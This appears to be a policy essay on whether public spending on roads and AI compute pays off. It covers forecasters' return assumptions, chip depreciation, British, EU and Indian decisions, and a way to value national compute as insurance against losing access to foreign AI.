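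The amounts also suggest that any late surge of enthusiasm added little to the spending. The 1987 law had authorised $87.6 billion over five years, or $17.5 billion a year. The Bush administration proposed $118 billion over five years for the new law, or $23.6 billion a year, according to a summary held by the Eno Center for Transportation (2023). Congress approved $24.8 billion a year, 5% more than the proposal. The research could have influenced the administration's proposal, which came after 1989, but the proposal also followed years of lobbying by states and the road industry.

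Politicians did talk about productivity. One aim of the Senate's bill was to raise productivity in transport "through systematic attention to costs and benefits", according to the summary on Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 96*, which is more modest than reviving the productivity of the whole economy. At the signing, Bush called efficient transport essential to a productive economy, but reporters picked up the line "jobs, jobs, jobs".

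More federal money did not clearly lead to more building. Tatom found that federal grants for major public capital projects rose by 39.6% between 1989 and 1993, nearly twice as fast as GDP, while public investment barely changed as a share of GDP. Tatom concluded that states and cities had cut their own spending. The recession may explain some of those cuts, since it reduced state and city tax revenue.

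By the late 1990s the Federal Highway Administration was publicising lower estimates, which showed the return on highways falling from 35% in the 1950s and 1960s to about 10% in the 1980s. Officials and researchers at a 1999 conference discussed how to present such figures. They thought rates of return might not persuade the public or legislators, and that case studies and individual stories often worked better. Supercomputing centres later used success stories in a similar way.

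### What official forecasters assume

Official forecasters now assume much smaller returns than Aschauer found. In a 2016 report, the CBO assumed that federal investment, including education and research, earns about 5% a year on average, half the return it assumed for private investment. Schultze had calculated that Aschauer's estimates made infrastructure four times as productive as private capital. The CBO also assumed that states, cities and private organisations cut their own investment by about a third of any federal increase.

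The CBO also allows for delays, which can be long. An internal CBO memo from 1992 found that agencies spent only 17% of federal highway money in the first year, 52% in the second and the rest over the next four. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Infrastructure Spending Won't Jump Start the Economy* (1993) used these figures to argue that Clinton's fund would create jobs too late to help in the recession. That was a good argument against the fund as a stimulus, but it has little bearing on what the finished roads would be worth.

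In August 2024, the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), published its method for estimating how public investment affects potential output. It expects a permanent increase in public investment of 1% of GDP to raise potential output by just under 0.5% after five years and about 2.5% after fifty. By the end of the fifth year, the government would have spent an extra 5% of GDP, so each extra £1 would be adding just under 10p a year. At Aschauer's estimated return of 70 cents a year on each dollar, output would be 3.5% higher by then.

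The fifty-year figure suits roads but not chips. Suppose a government spends £1 billion a year on either roads or chips, and either would earn a gross return of 22% a year.

| | Roads | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Annual depreciation | 2% | 25% |
| Value at which the stock levels off | £50bn | £4bn |
| Share of that value reached after 10 years | 18% | 94% |
| Share reached after 50 years | 64% | Over 99% |
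| Extra output a year once the stock levels off | £11bn | £0.88bn |

The chips eventually add less to annual output than the government spends each year to maintain the stock of chips. An analyst who applied the OBR's long-run figure to a computing budget would be assuming that today's chips will still be useful decades from now. The way governments record spending makes this mistake easier. The National Audit Office says that all spending by UKRI, the public research funder, counts as capital spending.

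### Britain's decisions came before its estimates

In August 2024, a new British government shelved an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the previous government had promised both without setting aside the money. London Economics had published high return estimates for earlier British supercomputers in 2019, but favourable estimates did not prevent the government from shelving the Edinburgh machine.

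| Date | Decision | New evidence on returns |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Government shelves the Edinburgh machine | None beyond the 2019 evaluation and general studies of research |
| January 2025 | Ministers promise to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold | A forecast of what AI could add to the whole economy |
| June 2025 | Government revives the Edinburgh machine, at up to £750m | None found |
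| March 2026 | None | Evaluation of ARCHER2 |
| June 2026 | Ministers announce a separate £750m AI supercomputer | None found |
| Late 2026 | None | Government estimate of £6 for every £1 spent on AI compute |

Ministers promised the twentyfold expansion when it reportedly still had no business case, the document in which officials set out why a project is needed, what it will cost and what the alternatives are. Announcing the target first made it harder to conclude later that a tenfold expansion, or more money for rented chips, would be better. Departments may have had return estimates that they did not publish, but the public estimates for ARCHER2 and AI compute came too late to have guided the earlier decisions.

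Benefit-cost ratios might not have made much difference to spending decisions. The National Audit Office found that decision-makers do not rely mainly on these ratios when they compare research facilities, because the benefits of any one proposal are so hard to express in money. This is sensible if the ratios are unreliable. But if a ratio isn't used to choose between projects, it is mostly useful for defending a choice already made, and nobody has much reason to make it accurate.

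The auditors found the written reasons for a project more useful, but these were sometimes unclear too. Some earlier business cases seriously underestimated how hard their projects would be. UKRI fixed budgets before it understood the costs, and at first did too little to challenge its research councils, which wanted their own projects approved. It spent £46 million of a £49 million budget upgrading a research aircraft that it then decided to retire. Still, 58% of the projects in its main infrastructure fund reported no major problem that threatened their results.

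The National Audit Office also recommended that UKRI find a way to compare new facilities, maintenance and direct research funding. A ratio for one computer is not enough to choose among them. Restoring the research facilities of English universities to full working order would cost an estimated £5.6 billion, while the Edinburgh machine will cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years. If a laboratory's microscopes are broken, repairing them might do more for research than faster simulations.

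The audit office credits its own work with £5.3 billion of savings and other benefits in 2024, or about £53 for every £1 it cost. Even if that is right, doubling the number of auditors would probably not double the savings, since they presumably look first where they expect to find the most waste. Doubling the available computing time would probably not double its returns either, since the best projects should get time first.

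### A European plan without a published return

A search found no impact assessment that estimated the economic return of the EU's AI gigafactories, and no opinion on that return from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office. Either may exist, but neither has featured in the public case for the plan. In 2024, before the EU proposed the gigafactories, the auditors examined its earlier support for AI. They criticised the investment targets as vague and unchanged since 2018, and found that the European Commission did not monitor results well enough.

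The main public evidence of demand was the 76 expressions of interest in building sites, which did not show what the sites would add to the economy. Since most of the planned EU money is not yet committed, the Commission could still publish an estimate of this for each site, including one for the case where demand for computing is much lower than bidders expect. It could also fund two or three sites first and compare customers' use of the computing time with the forecasts. That would give up some of the speed and scale that supporters consider essential, but if demand was weak, the Commission would find out after spending less.

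### Costs outside India's AI budget

Grigorian warns that governments often measure the budget costs of AI policies poorly, a problem that matters especially in countries with little money to spare. India publishes the budget of its AI Mission, but it has also announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators, and no ministry has to cover the lost revenue from its own budget.

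Suppose that some of these companies would have come to India without the tax holiday, and that together they pay Rs 944 crore (about US$108 million) a year less in tax because of it. Over twenty years, discounted at 7%, the lost revenue is worth Rs 10,000 crore, as much as the whole AI Mission. If none of the companies would have come without the holiday, India loses no tax on their profits and gains some jobs and local spending, although it still has to supply the power. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how many companies would have come anyway.

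Other commitments are just as easy to overlook. Uzbekistan offers data centres cheaper electricity as well as tax exemptions. If the discounted price is below the cost of supply, the loss may first appear in a power company's accounts and affect the government's budget only when the company needs a bailout. Similarly, a loan guarantee has no recorded cost until the borrower fails to repay.

Grigorian recommends that poorer countries improve governance and make it easier for businesses to put AI to productive use, which requires much less capital than buying chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's expects AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.5% a year across 106 countries. Moody's also warned that governments with weak finances must choose between taking more financial risk now and joining in later. For such a government, the relevant comparison is between a cluster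 and other ways to spread AI, such as reliable electricity, training or cheaper internet access.

### Reasons that do not depend on growth

A government may reasonably buy compute that adds little to GDP, for instance because its intelligence agency cannot send secret data to a foreign data centre. The Carnegie Endowment makes a broader security argument, that an AI race led by authoritarian governments would raise the risk of catastrophic accidents because such governments suppress dissent and hide failures. This is a reason for democracies to have enough capacity between them, but not for each one to own a large cluster.

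Research independence is another reason to fund public computing. A university team may want to study the failures of a company's AI models or spend years on a question with no commercial value. If the team depends on the company for computing time, the company can refuse to provide it. Public machines give researchers another source of computing time, but not access to models that a company keeps secret.

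Economists have no good way to price independence or national security, so they often use cost-effectiveness analysis. The government decides what it needs, such as 10 million chip hours a year under public control, and looks for the cheapest way to get them. It might find that reserved time in a privately owned domestic data centre is enough for university research but not for secret work. This method cannot show whether meeting the need is worth the cost. Ministers have to decide that and defend their decision openly.

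Bargaining power is easier to value. If the invented country spends £5 billion a year on foreign AI and owning some compute helps it negotiate prices 2% lower, it saves £100 million a year. The world as a whole gains nothing from this, because foreign suppliers lose the same amount. The saving also depends on a credible threat to stop buying, which a government can't make if it has chips but no competitive models.

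Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or restored their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies may pay a lot to avoid relying on another country's promise of access. But a navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while a country that wants its own leading AI models has to keep paying for new ones.

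Good relations may sometimes protect a country's access to AI models better than owning chips does. In June 2026, a US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, the US government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. A country among those partners would have regained access to Mythos without owning any data centres.

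### Putting a price on the insurance

The insurance formula multiplies the chance of a cut-off by the loss that domestic compute would prevent, but nobody knows that chance. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios for middle powers, and a forecaster can likewise work through several cases. It also helps to calculate how likely a cut-off would have to be for the purchase to make sense.

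Suppose the invented country's £1 billion AI site has to earn £210 million a year to break even, and ordinary use brings in £150 million. Its value as insurance then has to cover the other £60 million. As before, the country gains £30 billion a year from foreign AI, and the site could prevent a tenth of the loss if that AI were cut off.

| Length of cut-off | Total loss | Loss prevented | Yearly chance needed |
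|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days, as with Fable in 2026 | £1.56bn | £156m | 38% |
| Three months | £7.5bn | £750m | 8% |
| One year | £30bn | £3bn | 2% |

A minister who supports the site as protection against short interruptions would have to expect one every two or three years. A three-month cut-off about every twelve years would also justify it. The estimate for a year-long cut-off probably overstates the loss, because firms would find other suppliers or return to older methods.

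The calculation may also understate the value of protection. Households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because losing a home would be ruinous. A country might likewise pay extra to keep its hospitals and power grid running. In a long dispute, though, the foreign government might block replacement chips, which would weaken the protection.

Forecasters should state the insurance value separately from growth because it needs different evidence. Records of users and sales can show whether a machine has raised output, but ten years without a cut-off would be weak evidence for or against an estimated annual risk of 5%. If a ministry combines the two in a single ratio, it can always excuse disappointing growth by citing protection against a crisis that has not happened yet.

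A separate figure for the site's insurance value also makes it easier to compare the site with a contract for priority access to private chips. If the contract costs £20 million a year and would prevent the same loss, the site's insurance is worth at most £20 million a year, even if the formula gives a higher value.

### When waiting for proof costs more

The best reply to sceptics is that refusing to build can also be expensive. A large British AI site takes almost three years from approval to first operation, so a government that waits for convincing evidence before starting could miss the years when the capacity would have been most valuable. Some evidence cannot exist in advance, because nobody can observe what researchers would do with a machine larger than any they have used.

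Britain's experience supports this reply. The Edinburgh project was shelved for ten months, and without that pause the gap between ARCHER2 and its successor might have been much shorter. The pause did not produce a published estimate of the new machine's return, so taxpayers learned little from a delay that hurt researchers.

Waiting is worthwhile when it produces information that could change the decision. Suppose a machine has an equal chance of being worth £600 million more than it costs or £400 million less. Building it now has an expected value of £100 million. If a two-year trial could reveal which case is true, the government could build only in the good case, for an expected value of £300 million, assuming the delay does no harm. But if the delay reduced the net value of a successful machine from £600 million to less than £200 million, building immediately would be better.

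The government can often avoid this choice by running the trial during construction and buying the chips last. If abandoning the site would lose £50 million, the expected value is half of £600 million minus half of £50 million, or £275 million, and the project is not delayed. That is nearly as good as waiting at no cost, and much better than ordering everything on the first day.

A lottery for rented chips would be a suitable trial. It could show how many applicants would have found computing elsewhere, although rented chips may be too few or too loosely connected for the largest projects, and two years is too short to see most research spillovers. The government should decide before the trial begins which results would make it buy fewer chips, because many people will want to fill the building with chips once it is finished.
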